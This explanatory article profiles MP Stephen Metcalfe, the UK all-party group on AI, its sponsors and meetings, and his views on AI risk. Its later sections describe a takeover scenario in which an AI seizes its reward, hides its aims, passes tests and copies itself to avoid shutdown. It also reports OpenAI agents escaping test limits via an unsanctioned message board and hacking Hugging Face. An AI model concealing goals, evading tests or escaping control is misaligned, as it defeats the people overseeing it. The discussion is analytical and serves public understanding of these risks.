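# Stephen Metcalfe and the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence

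## Who is Stephen Metcalfe, and what is the all-party group on AI?

Stephen Metcalfe is a British Conservative politician who represented South Basildon and East Thurrock, a constituency in Essex, in the House of Commons from 2010 to 2024. He founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (the AI group) with Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, and they co-chaired it until Metcalfe lost his seat. The group brings experts to Westminster to talk to MPs and peers about AI and publishes what they said. It cannot pass laws, compel witnesses or oblige ministers to answer.

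Metcalfe, born in Walthamstow in 1966, worked in his family's printing business before he entered Parliament. As a councillor in Epping Forest, he was responsible for customer services, ICT and "e-government". He stood for the Conservatives in Ilford South in 2005 and lost. In 2010 he won South Basildon and East Thurrock with a majority of 5,772, which had grown to 19,922 by 2019. In July 2024 he came third, and James McMurdock of Reform UK won the seat.

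In Parliament he specialised in science. He sat on the Commons Science and Technology Committee from 2010 to 2019, chaired it in 2016–17, and served again from 2022 to 2024, by which time it had become the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Science Committee, under either name). In 2018 he was the government's envoy for the Year of Engineering and travelled the country promoting diversity in the profession. He also introduced the bill that became the Powers of Attorney Act 2023, which let people use a digital process to give someone else authority over their affairs. In 2012 the website ConservativeHome counted him among the minority of Conservative backbenchers who had never voted against the government on anything significant.

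### All-party groups and select committees

Metcalfe worked on AI in both the AI group and the Science Committee at the same time. The two are easy to confuse because both hold meetings where experts give "evidence" and both publish reports. Metcalfe also chaired the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, which, despite its name, is an all-party group dating from 1939 and not a committee of Parliament.

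The Science Committee is a select committee, an official committee of one House. Only MPs sit on it, the parties divide the seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the Commons, and the House pays for the staff. It can summon witnesses and demand papers. By convention the government replies to its reports, normally within two months. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) is the transcript of a typical session, held on 8 November 2023. Eight MPs, including Metcalfe, questioned Matt Clifford, who had just represented the prime minister at the UK's AI Safety Summit, and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant at the science department.

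An all-party group is more like a club. Such groups "have no official status within Parliament", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, a web page that tracks the AI group's entries in the official register. Both MPs and peers can join, which is how Clement-Jones could be co-chair. Speakers attend voluntarily. An outside organisation, called the secretariat, often does the office work, and companies or charities sometimes pay for this. Ministers don't have to respond to the group, but they may attend its meetings. In February 2024, Saqib Bhatti, then a technology minister, took part in the AI group's discussion of the government's plans for regulating AI, according to the 2024–25 programme, Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

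All-party groups also have to register again after every general election. The All-Party Parliamentary Health Group's *Registration Form for All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2024) is a completed copy of the official form. The form requires every group, including those that existed in the last parliament, to hold an inaugural meeting, elect its officers there and apply within 28 days. Each group must also describe its purpose in no more than 50 words.

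Big Innovation Centre, the London think tank that serves as the AI group's secretariat, overstates both the group's status and its own in its publicity. It calls the group "the only permanent, authoritative voice within the UK Parliament" on AI, but the group is not permanent, since it must register again after each election, and the Science Committee has the better claim to authority. In the 2024–25 programme, Big Innovation Centre also describes itself as "appointed by the UK Parliament", though Parliament does not appoint the secretariats of informal groups.

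### When the group began

Metcalfe has given two dates for the group's founding. In January 2023 he told the Science Committee that he had started it in 2016, out of concern that AI would replace his constituents. In *Driving Science & Technology*, a page on his website, he dated it to 2017 and gave a broader reason: he and Clement-Jones wanted parliamentarians to pay more attention to both the opportunities and the risks of AI.

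The 2016 and 2017 founding dates are compatible. *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*, a page by the think tank Big Innovation Centre, describes an extraordinary general meeting in 2016 and the group's establishment in January 2017. King's College London's *King's staff and students part of All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* also gives January 2017. The register history at Parallel Parliament shows sponsorship from 23 January 2017 and a first registration on 29 March 2017. The founders probably met in 2016, launched the group in January 2017 and registered it with Parliament two months later, so 2017 is the better choice for a single date.

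### Officers, advisers and secretariat

Metcalfe's fellow officers in March 2017 came from Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party and the crossbenches of the Lords, as well as from his own party. The list grew over the years to include Lord Willetts, a former science minister. Fifteen officers came off it on 13 December 2023, as groups adjusted to a new limit of four officers each. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP who sat on the Science Committee with Metcalfe, became a vice-chair the following month.

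Since October 2024 the co-chairs have been Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, and Clement-Jones, who provides continuity with Metcalfe's time. The vice-chairs are Butler and the Conservative peer Lord Ranger of Northwood. Big Innovation Centre's 2026–27 programme, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, lists all four in the same posts, with thirty more MPs and thirteen more peers as ordinary members.

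Big Innovation Centre, under its chief executive Birgitte Andersen, is the group's secretariat and does its day-to-day work. It organises the programme and publications, manages relations with partners and handles what it calls "advocacy and outreach". In *Driving digital transformation with APPGs*, it also presents itself as secretariat to the all-party groups on blockchain and digital finance.

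The group also has an advisory board of people from outside Parliament. The secretariat says the board's job is to give feedback, shape strategy with the parliamentary officers and offer direction for the group's initiatives. Of the twenty people on the board in the 2026–27 programme, thirteen work for companies, including Meta, BT, Santander and Deloitte, and four are academics. The other three come from the British Standards Institution, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research organisation) and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Universities seem to value the seats. When James Marshall, who directs Sheffield's Centre for Machine Intelligence, joined the board, the University of Sheffield announced it under the headline *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board*.

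### Who pays

The sponsors do not hand the group cash, and Parallel Parliament has no direct financial benefits on record for it. They pay Big Innovation Centre, and the group declares the centre's work as a benefit in kind, meaning a service it receives free. These are the sponsors that the group has named in the register:

| Period | Organisations paying Big Innovation Centre |
|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
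| January 2020 to January 2021 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution, CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
| January 2021 to January 2023 | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| January 2023 to the 2024 election | British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
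| October 2024 to October 2025 | Deloitte, EY, CMS, Osborne Clarke, BT, Capgemini, Cognizant, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Santander, AMI, Favom, Uptitude, WindWorkX, Brunel University London, Queen Mary University of London, British Standards Institution, Centre for the Governance of AI, Innovate UK |

Deloitte appears in every row, and so does the law firm CMS if you count Olswang, which it absorbed. Consultants and lawyers have been steadier backers than companies that build AI, such as Microsoft and Oracle, which appear only in 2020.

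Parallel Parliament's history gives no amounts for Metcalfe's years. *APPG Register Changes* (2026), from the civic-technology charity mySociety, compares successive editions of the register and covers the period after him. The group valued the secretariat's work at between £90,001 and £91,500 for the year from 21 October 2024. The register gives only the total, but an even split among the nineteen sponsors would be a little under £5,000 each. The sum is not unusual for an all-party group. The health group declared just over £100,000 for its secretariat in the following year, and the assistive technology group just over £120,000.

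The AI group's next declaration, covering 26 January to 20 October 2026, was for between £49,501 and £51,000, according to the following instalment of mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026). That is about a quarter less per month than the previous declaration. It is also less informative, since it names only Big Innovation Centre and no organisation behind it. The register also named only the centre for the two years from January 2018.

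### Do sponsors buy access?

The worry about all-party groups is that a company's £5,000 gets it access to legislators in a parliamentary building. The Commons Committee on Standards, which oversees MPs' conduct, found "a significant risk of improper access and influence by commercial entities" through such groups, as quoted in mySociety's *What have we learned about APPGs?*. The committee also called the groups a valuable part of how Parliament works, and its warning was about all-party groups in general, not this one in particular.

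The AI group's secretariat, Big Innovation Centre, openly sells the chance to mix with politicians. In its membership leaflet, *2021 APPG AI Membership* (2023), it offered a network that included politicians and policymakers, and an "Opportunity to Impact the financial, social, political and regulatory future". On its current page, it promises associates of the group priority invitations to events and advertises receptions for around 200 guests, typically on the terrace at Parliament or in other grand London venues.

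The group's advisory board had twenty members in the 2024–25 programme. Nineteen came from the nineteen organisations that were paying for the secretariat that year, one from each, and the other came from Onfido, an identity-verification company. Nearly every outsider with a formal say in the group's direction therefore worked for one of its funders. This does not prove that the funders bought their seats, since a firm keen enough to give its time may also be willing to contribute to the costs.

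In the group's defence, it declares its funding in a public register, which is the only reason anyone can make the comparison above. Its reports, events calendar and membership lists are also public, and Big Innovation Centre says it has always followed anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines. The rules have also become stricter. All-party groups must now publish additional information on their websites or supply it on request, as mySociety explains. The sponsors also vary. They include Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has no product to sell to the NHS.

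For most years, the group's disclosures show clearly who paid. Those for 2018, 2019 and 2026 name only the secretariat, so readers can't tell whether anyone else funded the secretariat's work. Disclosure also can't show whether sponsors' views got a warmer hearing than critics' views. The sums are modest and the group has no powers, which limits how much a sponsor could buy. Sponsors could more plausibly influence which subjects the group takes up and which experts it hears, and the advisory board has a say in both.

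### Questions and opinions

Much of what Metcalfe said on record about AI was in questions to witnesses at the Science Committee, and questions are weak evidence of what the questioner believes. An MP may put an industry's complaint to a regulator and a campaigner's fear to a company without holding either view. Questions do show what an MP thought worth the committee's time, and sometimes the questioner explains why he is asking, as Metcalfe did when he told the committee what had led him to start the AI group.

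His signed articles are better evidence of his views. In *Stephen Metcalfe MP*, a piece for the recruitment company Nash Squared, he described himself as "steadfast" in his belief that the UK would lead the world in all future technologies. That is plainly his own opinion, although a series about "Parliamentary Tech Champions" was likely to attract optimistic views. The AI group's reports need the most care, because they largely record what invited speakers said, and Metcalfe did not necessarily agree with a statement just because he was in the chair.

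## What has the group investigated and recommended?

The AI group does most of its work through evidence meetings, where experts speak and then take questions. It holds at least six a year, normally in Parliament on a Monday evening. Metcalfe (2019) wrote in *We must reshape the national education system to accommodate AI skills* that he had heard from over 140 experts by the summer of 2019. The group's clearest recommendation in its own name came in December 2017, when it asked the government to appoint a minister for AI.

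### How a meeting becomes a publication

Big Innovation Centre, the group's secretariat, publishes a programme that gives each meeting a topic and a list of questions. After the meeting, a rapporteur writes it up, and the centre publishes the document under the group's abbreviated name, APPG AI. In 2020 the rapporteur was Désirée Remmert, who worked for the secretariat, and in January 2025 it was Birgitte Andersen, the centre's chief executive.

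The group's documents combine transcript and summary, in proportions that have changed over the years. APPG AI's *What is AI?* (2017), on the group's first meeting, carried a notice that it reflected the views of the people giving evidence. By 2020 the secretariat was calling its documents "parliamentary briefs" and opening them with a long essay by the rapporteur, with the speakers' statements at the back. APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025) has four pages of action points before the speakers' contributions. The secretariat describes it as "a transcript and summary" and warns that it leaves some points out.

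A speaker's statement is good evidence only of what that speaker thinks, and the rapporteur's essay is evidence of what the secretariat took from the meeting. The action points are the easiest part to misread because they look like a parliamentary body's recommendations, but the pages that list them record no vote or endorsement by members. It is therefore more accurate to credit them to the secretariat's summary of a meeting than to "Parliament" or "MPs".

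Some publications that carry the group's name did not come from a single meeting. Niki Iliadis of Big Innovation Centre wrote one of these, the skills report *Learning to Learn* (Iliadis, 2018), with the accountancy firm KPMG, which had recently been a sponsor. *Learning to Learn* lists Metcalfe and Clement-Jones among fourteen contributors, which shows that the co-chairs were involved but not that the report was an agreed position of the group.

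The documents' dates also need checking. The cover of APPG AI's *Democratising Artificial Intelligence* (2023), about a meeting on generative AI in education, gives both September 2022 and September 2023, of which the later is correct.

### The 2017 findings

The group's first findings report, by APPG AI (2017), drew on a year with seven evidence meetings. It has one "key recommendation", the minister, and about 25 smaller calls for action in six policy areas. The main ones were:

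| Policy area | What the group called for |
|---|---|
| Data | A National Data Charter on how organisations may use and reuse data; public-sector access to private data |
| Infrastructure | 5G and full-fibre broadband in every region; a target date for "AI friendly" infrastructure, such as 2025 for a basic version |
| Skills | AI lessons at all levels of education; better training for computing teachers; more emphasis on creativity and problem-solving |
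| Innovation | Incentives for small firms to adopt AI; investment in firms rich in intellectual property |
| Trade | A specialist body to promote AI exports; research into double taxation |
| Accountability | Responsibility for organisations that use algorithms; standardised records of how they reach decisions; audits; corporate ethics boards; an international forum |

Most of what the group said about risk is in the accountability section. The group worried that most algorithms were opaque, so nobody could trace how they got from the data to the result, yet organisations were already using them for decisions in healthcare, employment and finance. It proposed that organisations keep records in a standard form and that the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation set up audits to hold them to account. The group wanted these audits to act as a "watchdog", but it did not propose penalties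 for a firm that failed one.

The minister would be based in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across departments. The role's five objectives were mostly promotional: to produce a plan for spreading the economic benefits of AI, coordinate half a dozen new or expanding public bodies, champion AI across government, keep "public faith high" and make the UK competitive. None of them mentioned preventing harm, although accountability was one of the six policy areas.

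By September 2026 the UK had a minister for AI who attended Cabinet. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science Committee, congratulated Kanishka Narayan on the new role in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the Cabinet Office and the business department. The role is close to what the group had asked for, but Onwurah wrote nearly nine years after that request and did not mention the group, so there is little basis for crediting the group.

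No annual findings report seems to be available for any year after 2017. The nearest equivalent is APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022), a brief that followed three round tables in 2021 and gave feedback on the government's National AI Strategy. The group's other output since 2017 is largely write-ups of individual meetings.

### Two meetings on education

The group discussed education repeatedly in Metcalfe's time. In about March 2019 (the participants' accounts are undated), he and Clement-Jones chaired a meeting in the House of Lords on how AI could affect education, from teaching to assessment.

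Four people spoke at the session, according to CENTURY Tech's *CENTURY founder addresses parliamentary group on AI*. Priya Lakhani runs CENTURY Tech, which supplies AI teaching software to schools. Rose Luckin was a professor at University College London, Anthony Seldon was vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, and Joysy John was director of education at Nesta, an innovation foundation. The group published a video of the whole session.

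John's proposals are the ones on record, in Nesta's *How artificial intelligence tools can be used to improve education*. John wanted:

- public money for research and development, with priority for tools that help teachers and run the system
- a test-bed where companies could try their products in real schools and colleges
- a public commitment to a system of responsible data sharing in education by 2030
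- a prize, run by the exam authorities, for good uses of AI in assessment

These are mostly requests for the government to help bring AI into schools, though John also presented Nesta's code of ethics and ten questions for public bodies to ask before using AI to make decisions. The test-bed was probably the strongest idea, because there was so little evidence that the products worked. Nick Gibb (2019), then a minister at the Department for Education, praised some examples in *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament that June, but conceded that the impact of AI in the classroom "remains largely unevidenced".

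The four speakers were well qualified, but all had recently appeared before the Commons Education Committee for its inquiry into the "fourth industrial revolution". Luckin and John appeared in October 2018, Seldon in December and Lakhani in January 2019. Seldon, Luckin and Lakhani also had ties to Clement-Jones, one of the chairs, and signed the foreword to The Institute for Ethical AI in Education's *Towards a shared Vision of Ethical AI in Education* with him. There is nothing improper about a shared interest in ethics, but people who already work with the chairman are unlikely to tell him much that he hasn't heard.

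The group returned to the subject online on 23 March 2020, days after the government announced that schools would close because of Covid-19. The resulting brief was APPG AI's *AI in Education* (2020), subtitled "Embedding AI tools into teaching curricula". The seven speakers, none of whom came from a sponsor, included a school science lead, a manager from the exams regulator Ofqual and the head of a company that makes learning software. They were warier than John had been.

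Several speakers complained that companies were marketing products as "AI" when they contained none, and making unproven claims about the benefits. Kaska Porayska-Pomsta, a professor at University College London, objected to calling AI in schools "inevitable" and wanted more research on how it affects children's development. She saw promise in tutoring systems that follow a pupil's progress moment by moment, and in AI companions that help children practise communication. Andy Lester of Ofqual described research on software to catch mistakes in exam marking, but according to the brief, the software needed a great deal of reliable test data and might not arrive soon.

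The brief came out seven months later and includes material from after the meeting. It quotes Michael Thomas, who directs the Centre for Educational Neuroscience at Birkbeck, on how home schooling had "often felt like the Victorian classroom model". Schools had only just closed on 23 March, so he must have written or revised the statement after that date. Remmert also brought in a McKinsey study and the row over A-level results that August, when Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust grades after the government cancelled exams. She suggested that the meeting had foreshadowed the row. She called the model statistical in one place and "AI-supported" in another, although the speakers had complained about this kind of loose labelling.

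The group held a further meeting on AI-based assessment on 19 October 2020, responding quickly to a controversy. Another APPG AI brief, *AI in Education* (2020), covers the meeting.

### Meetings since Metcalfe left

Clement-Jones and Metcalfe's successor, Allison Gardner, have kept the format. The group's 2025 programme covered subjects such as cyber security, copyright, defence and mental health.

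The group met on 20 January 2025 to discuss AI in government. It asked where AI could make public services and welfare more efficient, and where human judgement should take over. The file is labelled January 2024, but the brief and the programme give 2025, and Gardner, who co-chaired, entered Parliament only in July 2024.

Jon Atkin, who runs Favom, a company selling AI software that summarises patient records, recalled visiting a hospital about 25 years earlier and seeing two large boxes of files about one six-month-old baby. The paediatrician told him it was impossible to read that much paper. Atkin complained that public bodies buy from familiar brands and that their procurement rules shut out small firms. He said a sister company runs a procurement framework to solve this problem. The secretariat's action points call on the government to remove barriers for start-ups and small firms.

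Favom, Capgemini and Cognizant were paying for the secretariat that year, and their speakers made up half of the six-person panel. This is an example of the worry about access. However, the action points did not simply follow the sponsors' interests. They also call for less reliance on large technology firms, which would not obviously benefit Capgemini, and for rules to stop AI from making final decisions on welfare and human rights.

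On 5 June 2025 the group hosted a breakfast on the Commons terrace with John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) gives this date, but its introduction gives 12 May and a committee room, which seem to be left over from another meeting. Edwards launched his office's AI and biometrics strategy at the breakfast. He promised a statutory code of practice for organisations that use AI, and closer oversight of automated recruitment decisions, the data developers use to train models, and police use of facial recognition.

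Dawn Butler, a vice-chair, warned that medical research had relied heavily on data about white men, and that AI trained on it would repeat the bias. Clement-Jones argued that privacy was a precondition for AI that people would accept, not a barrier to it. The commissioner's office had helped to organise the event, so it was more a launch event than a session of critical questioning. Three of the four other invited speakers came from sponsors: Deloitte, Osborne Clarke and Santander.

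The best-known guest was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. He appeared on 26 January 2026 at a meeting about the next wave of AI, alongside experts on quantum computing, medical AI and business software. APPG AI's advance questions included how to evaluate, align and safely deploy increasingly general AI systems. The law firm CMS, a long-standing sponsor, published an account of the answers, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

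LeCun argued that people mistake fluency for intelligence. Machines can handle language fairly easily because it is a sequence of discrete symbols, but the physical world produces messy sensor data that current models deal with only piecemeal. He therefore thought AI was still very far from matching human intelligence, and compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about turbojets in 1915. He expected future systems to work differently from today's language models.

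He advised regulating the deployment of AI but not its research and development. He argued that rules on research would stop innovators from sharing their work, end open-source AI and let the biggest companies capture the regulators. He wanted many open models because he expected people to get most of their information through AI, and every system to have biases, as every newspaper does. When the parliamentarians asked whether the UK needed an AI bill, he supported one that would speed up progress, for instance through infrastructure, but not one that would regulate the technology itself. None of the other three speakers called for a bill. One preferred rules for each sector, another thought it was too early for a bill, and the third wanted regulators to understand the technology first and not copy the US or the EU.

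The parliamentarians seem to have been more worried than the panel. One MP asked how they could avoid being hoodwinked and "protect the human race", and a peer pointed out that the Lords had debated superintelligence twice in three weeks. LeCun's reassurance holds only if dangerous systems need the kind of understanding that language models lack. According to the House of Commons letter, that July several OpenAI agents that were not superintelligent got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident fits another of LeCun's points, that today's agents are too hard to control to be the basis of future AI. But that is a reason to worry about the agents companies already use, and there was nobody on the panel to make that argument.

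### Signs of influence

There are few claims about the group's influence on government, and Big Innovation Centre makes the boldest. In a caption to its copy of Sandle (2018), *Strong state of artificial intelligence in the U.K*, the centre credits the group's "groundbreaking reports" with contributing to the creation of the government's Office for AI. The 2017 findings can't have contributed, because they already list the office among the new bodies that the minister would coordinate. Earlier theme reports might have helped, but the caption gives no evidence.

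The group's best-documented route to influence was through the House of Lords. Its secretariat, Big Innovation Centre, included the group's theme reports in its October 2017 submission to the Lords committee on AI, *Written evidence submitted to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2017). Clement-Jones chaired the committee, which reported in April 2018 and urged the country to put ethics at the centre of AI, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). Two departments and the Office for AI formally replied to the committee that June in the UK Government's *AI in the UK*. There seems to be no reply to the all-party group's own findings.

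Clement-Jones could take what he heard in the informal group to an official committee, and ministers sometimes attended the group's meetings. Influence of this kind is rarely cited, so a shortage of citations doesn't show that the group had no effect. A full search of government papers and Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, might also find more citations.

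## Which risks of AI did Metcalfe take seriously?

In his articles, Metcalfe wrote mostly about harms that AI could already cause or might soon cause, such as biased decisions, misuse of data and lost jobs. He was much more sceptical that people could lose control of AI altogether, and in January 2023 he told a witness that this was unrealistic. But the same morning he said he wanted regulation to prevent it, and four weeks later he pressed Microsoft, Google and BT about it.

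### The harms in his articles

In his July 2019 article on education, Metcalfe named six risks: data misuse, technological unemployment, manipulation, algorithmic bias, security threats and inequality. He presented them as things he had been "warned about", and he didn't rank them or say how likely they were. He returned only to those that mattered most in schools, such as bias, data misuse and the chance that only wealthier people would get access to the technology. He concluded confidently that the benefits of AI in education would "far outweigh the downsides", although a month earlier an education minister had admitted that there was little evidence of AI's impact in the classroom.

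The following year, Metcalfe (2020) wrote about actual failures in *Why we need to get AI right from the start*, an article for the New Statesman. He gave AI a great deal of credit for drug research and for keeping life fairly normal during lockdown, but thought the pandemic had also exposed the damage that skewed data and badly matched algorithms could do. His main example was online shopping. Companies had trained software on data collected before Covid-19 to predict what customers would want. When demand suddenly changed, the predictions failed and experts had to repair the systems. Metcalfe concluded that AI needs a "human-in-the-loop", a person who oversees the system and can step in, and he worried that many businesses had nobody with the skills to do it.

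The argument works well for shops, where staff soon notice that the wrong goods are piling up. It is weaker for bias, because someone who checks decisions one at a time may never see the pattern. Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, later warned the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about using "a human dummy" to rubber-stamp an AI's decisions and get around the rules. Metcalfe also left out the most obvious British example, the row over A-level grades, which was only a few weeks old. He asked how far people should let algorithms make decisions about health and education, but he didn't answer.

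### Has AI replaced anyone?

On 25 January 2023 the Science Committee held the first public session of its inquiry into AI governance. The witnesses were Osborne and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford. Metcalfe told them that he had started the all-party group partly because he feared for his constituents' jobs. Six or seven years later, he said, "we have not really seen any impact". He said AI had augmented people's work, and asked for specific examples of it replacing people.

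Cohen couldn't give any. The best he could offer was what happened to horses after the invention of the combustion engine. Metcalfe objected that this was only transport, and Cohen replied that transport was all horses could do. "We're a bit more flexible," said Metcalfe. Cohen agreed, and thought this flexibility was why AI could not yet do what people do and had not replaced them as engines replaced horses. He did not expect AI to encroach gradually, so a few quiet years would give Metcalfe little evidence about the years that followed.

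On the evidence of the time, Metcalfe had a fair point. Osborne also thought of AI mainly as a collaborator, and recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had wrongly predicted in 2016 that radiologists would be out of work within six years. But Osborne did have one example of replacement. Fashion brands were paying for computer-generated models, and people had laughed at him and his colleagues in 2013 for rating modelling 98% likely to be automatable.

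The outlook in 2026 is more worrying, though there is little British evidence. In *'AI is not killing all these jobs'*, Koopman (2026) reported for the newspaper City AM that hiring was falling faster in London than in any other major UK city. LinkedIn's UK boss did not think AI was the main cause. LinkedIn is well placed to see who is hiring, but its owner, Microsoft, sells AI to employers, so this opinion is not disinterested.

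More evidence is available from the United States. In *1m+ missing jobs*, an article for the news site Axios, Irwin and Brown (2026) described a November report by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers estimated that if white-collar jobs had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, there would have been about 33.4 million. The actual number was about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

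The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers also said that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of it. Their figures on junior jobs are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average, while in the wider economy it had hardly changed.

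Evidence on new graduates is consistent with this. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares college subjects by how exposed they are to AI. Among the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

This evidence supports Metcalfe's worry of 2016 better than his reassurance of 2023, though it doesn't prove that AI has replaced 1.5 million Americans and is even weaker evidence about Essex. The problem with his question is that he asked for cases of people whom AI had replaced, whereas the American researchers think the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". If so, there are no redundancies to report to a select committee. The line between augmenting and replacing workers is also less clear than he suggested, since a firm whose staff get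 more done with AI may recruit fewer of them.

### "Surely we can just pull the plug?"

Cohen's greater concern was that a superhuman AI, one better than people at almost any task, "could kill everyone". He had explained why to another MP, Tracey Crouch, before Metcalfe followed up on it. Developers train some AI systems much as people train dogs, by rewarding the behaviour they want. This works while the trainer controls the treats, but a dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer needs to obey. A bear would probably take the treats by force. Cohen argued that an AI that could seize control of its own reward would do so, and would then use all the energy it could get to keep that control, leaving none for people.

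Metcalfe called this a "Terminator" plot and asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen said that today we absolutely can, but that a system much smarter than people would avoid raising any alarm while they could still switch it off, and might already have copied itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe did not want to go down "that rabbit hole", because he thought it "an unrealistic scenario", and moved on to how to test AI systems.

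The two men agreed about the AI of January 2023, which people could switch off. They disagreed about a future system, and Cohen's case for worrying about that has four premises:

1. Somebody builds an AI that is much more capable than people in every domain.
2. The AI pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want.
3. It conceals this for as long as they could still stop it.
4. By the time they find out, it is too late.

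Metcalfe did not say which of these he rejected, but it was probably the idea of a superhuman AI, since he had just told Cohen that nothing about AI was intelligent. Osborne gave this view some support when he said that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster. But Osborne also thought AI might match or far exceed people this century, and Cohen gave a range from five years, which he considered unlikely, to more than sixty. The weaknesses of AI at the time were a poor guide to what later systems could do. Within months, as Metcalfe's own website noted, a newer model had passed the American bar exam with a score in the 90th percentile.

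The conflict of goals is the most debatable part of the argument. Osborne told the committee about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. The story shows that a reward can encourage behaviour the trainer never intended, but not that an AI trained with rewards will end up wanting the reward itself, let alone plan for years to secure it. Cohen was worried specifically about systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. He thought systems that only make predictions or imitate people would be much safer, so the risk depends a good deal on which kind companies choose to build.

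If an AI did have such a goal and could plan well, it would probably hide it, because it couldn't achieve anything once people switched it off. The best objection is that developers would probably build less capable systems first, and these would make clumsy attempts that people could catch and learn from. Cohen was less hopeful that there would be a warning. He told the committee that progress often comes in bursts and that the world might look much as it does today only months beforehand.

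Whether it would be too late to intervene depends partly on how well people can contain an AI. According to the House of Commons letter, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July 2026. Those agents were far less advanced than the system Cohen described, which makes "just pull the plug" sound too easy. But people found out about the escape, so it was also the kind of warning that Cohen thought might never come.

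"Unrealistic" was too strong a word. Metcalfe could reasonably have said that the scenario was remote or that it depended on several uncertain assumptions, but he dismissed it without giving a reason. Osborne then endorsed everything Cohen had said and called the bleak scenario "realistic", though not immediate. Two researchers from one university don't speak for the whole field, and Yann LeCun, the deep-learning pioneer who addressed the all-party group in 2026, would have been closer to Metcalfe's view.

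### Repeatability and its limits

Metcalfe was more interested in a practical problem, the opacity of AI systems, which the all-party group had complained about in 2017. He accepted that it was very difficult to explain how these "black boxes" reached their results, and suggested checking whether the results were repeatable instead, so that people could at least tell whether they were getting what they wanted from the system.

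Cohen thought repeatability was a good thing to look for, but that running a system through "a bunch of tests" would not help much if the worry was a catastrophe. This follows from his argument about rewards. He expected an AI to behave quite differently once it could take control, and testers can only observe it before then. An AI that was hiding its aims would also have good reason to pass the tests.

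Repeatability also has a more ordinary weakness, which the committee heard illustrated later that morning. Manish Patel, who runs the healthcare company Jiva.ai, described a system that seemed excellent at finding breast cancer in scans. When its developers investigated how it worked, they found that it was relying on a corner of the image where the diagnosis was already printed. It would presumably have kept getting the right answer on every scan with the same label. It took an explanation of how the system worked to expose the fault, so repeatability is a poor substitute for one.

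Metcalfe returned to the subject on 22 February, when he asked whether making algorithms more transparent and predictable would force developers to give up trade secrets. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, did not think so. He said a company could describe what its algorithm does without revealing how it had optimised it, or the system could be required to meet benchmarks. Shadbolt had already called it "a counsel of despair" to assume that black boxes must stay inexplicable.

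### Pressing the companies

About an hour after dismissing Cohen's scenario, Metcalfe brought it up again with Patel and Katherine Holden of the trade association techUK. He did "not necessarily buy into" a future in which machines take over and enslave everyone, but said that "obviously" some form of regulation was needed to prevent it. Cohen had not mentioned slavery. In his account, people would die because an AI had other uses for the energy. People can take precautions against something they doubt will happen, but few do so if they consider it truly unrealistic, and Metcalfe was talking about risks as far as 100 years away.

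Holden mainly talked about getting regulators to work together, with live facial recognition as her example. That may be sensible, but it has little to do with machines taking over. Patel came closer to addressing this by proposing stricter rules for AI that approaches human intelligence than for simple prediction tools. Metcalfe then asked about regulators' expertise and capacity.

He was more persistent at the session on 22 February, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard from Hugh Milward of Microsoft, Jen Gennai of Google and Adrian Joseph of BT. Metcalfe told them that "sci-fi becomes sci-fact" when the path to a technology is visible and requires no completely new discoveries, and asked whether people should be worried about where this was leading. Milward wasn't worried, because he saw AI as a co-pilot and not an autopilot. Gennai was excited as long as there were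 guardrails, and added that Google paid her to worry. Joseph was "uncomfortably excited", and his concerns included inequality and skills.

Metcalfe complained that they were looking only a short way ahead. He wanted to know what people should do now to avoid regretting the outcome in 50 years. Joseph had spoken of keeping a human in the loop, but Metcalfe said an AI might decide that people were hampering the task they had set it, and remove them. He asked whether there were "really no concerns" and whether nobody was thinking about how to prevent this.

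This was a better statement of the problem than his "Terminator" remark. In this version, an AI can be dangerous simply because people get in the way of its task, even if it has no malice or wish to rule. It also exposed a gap in his 2020 argument, in which he had treated the human in the loop as the safeguard.

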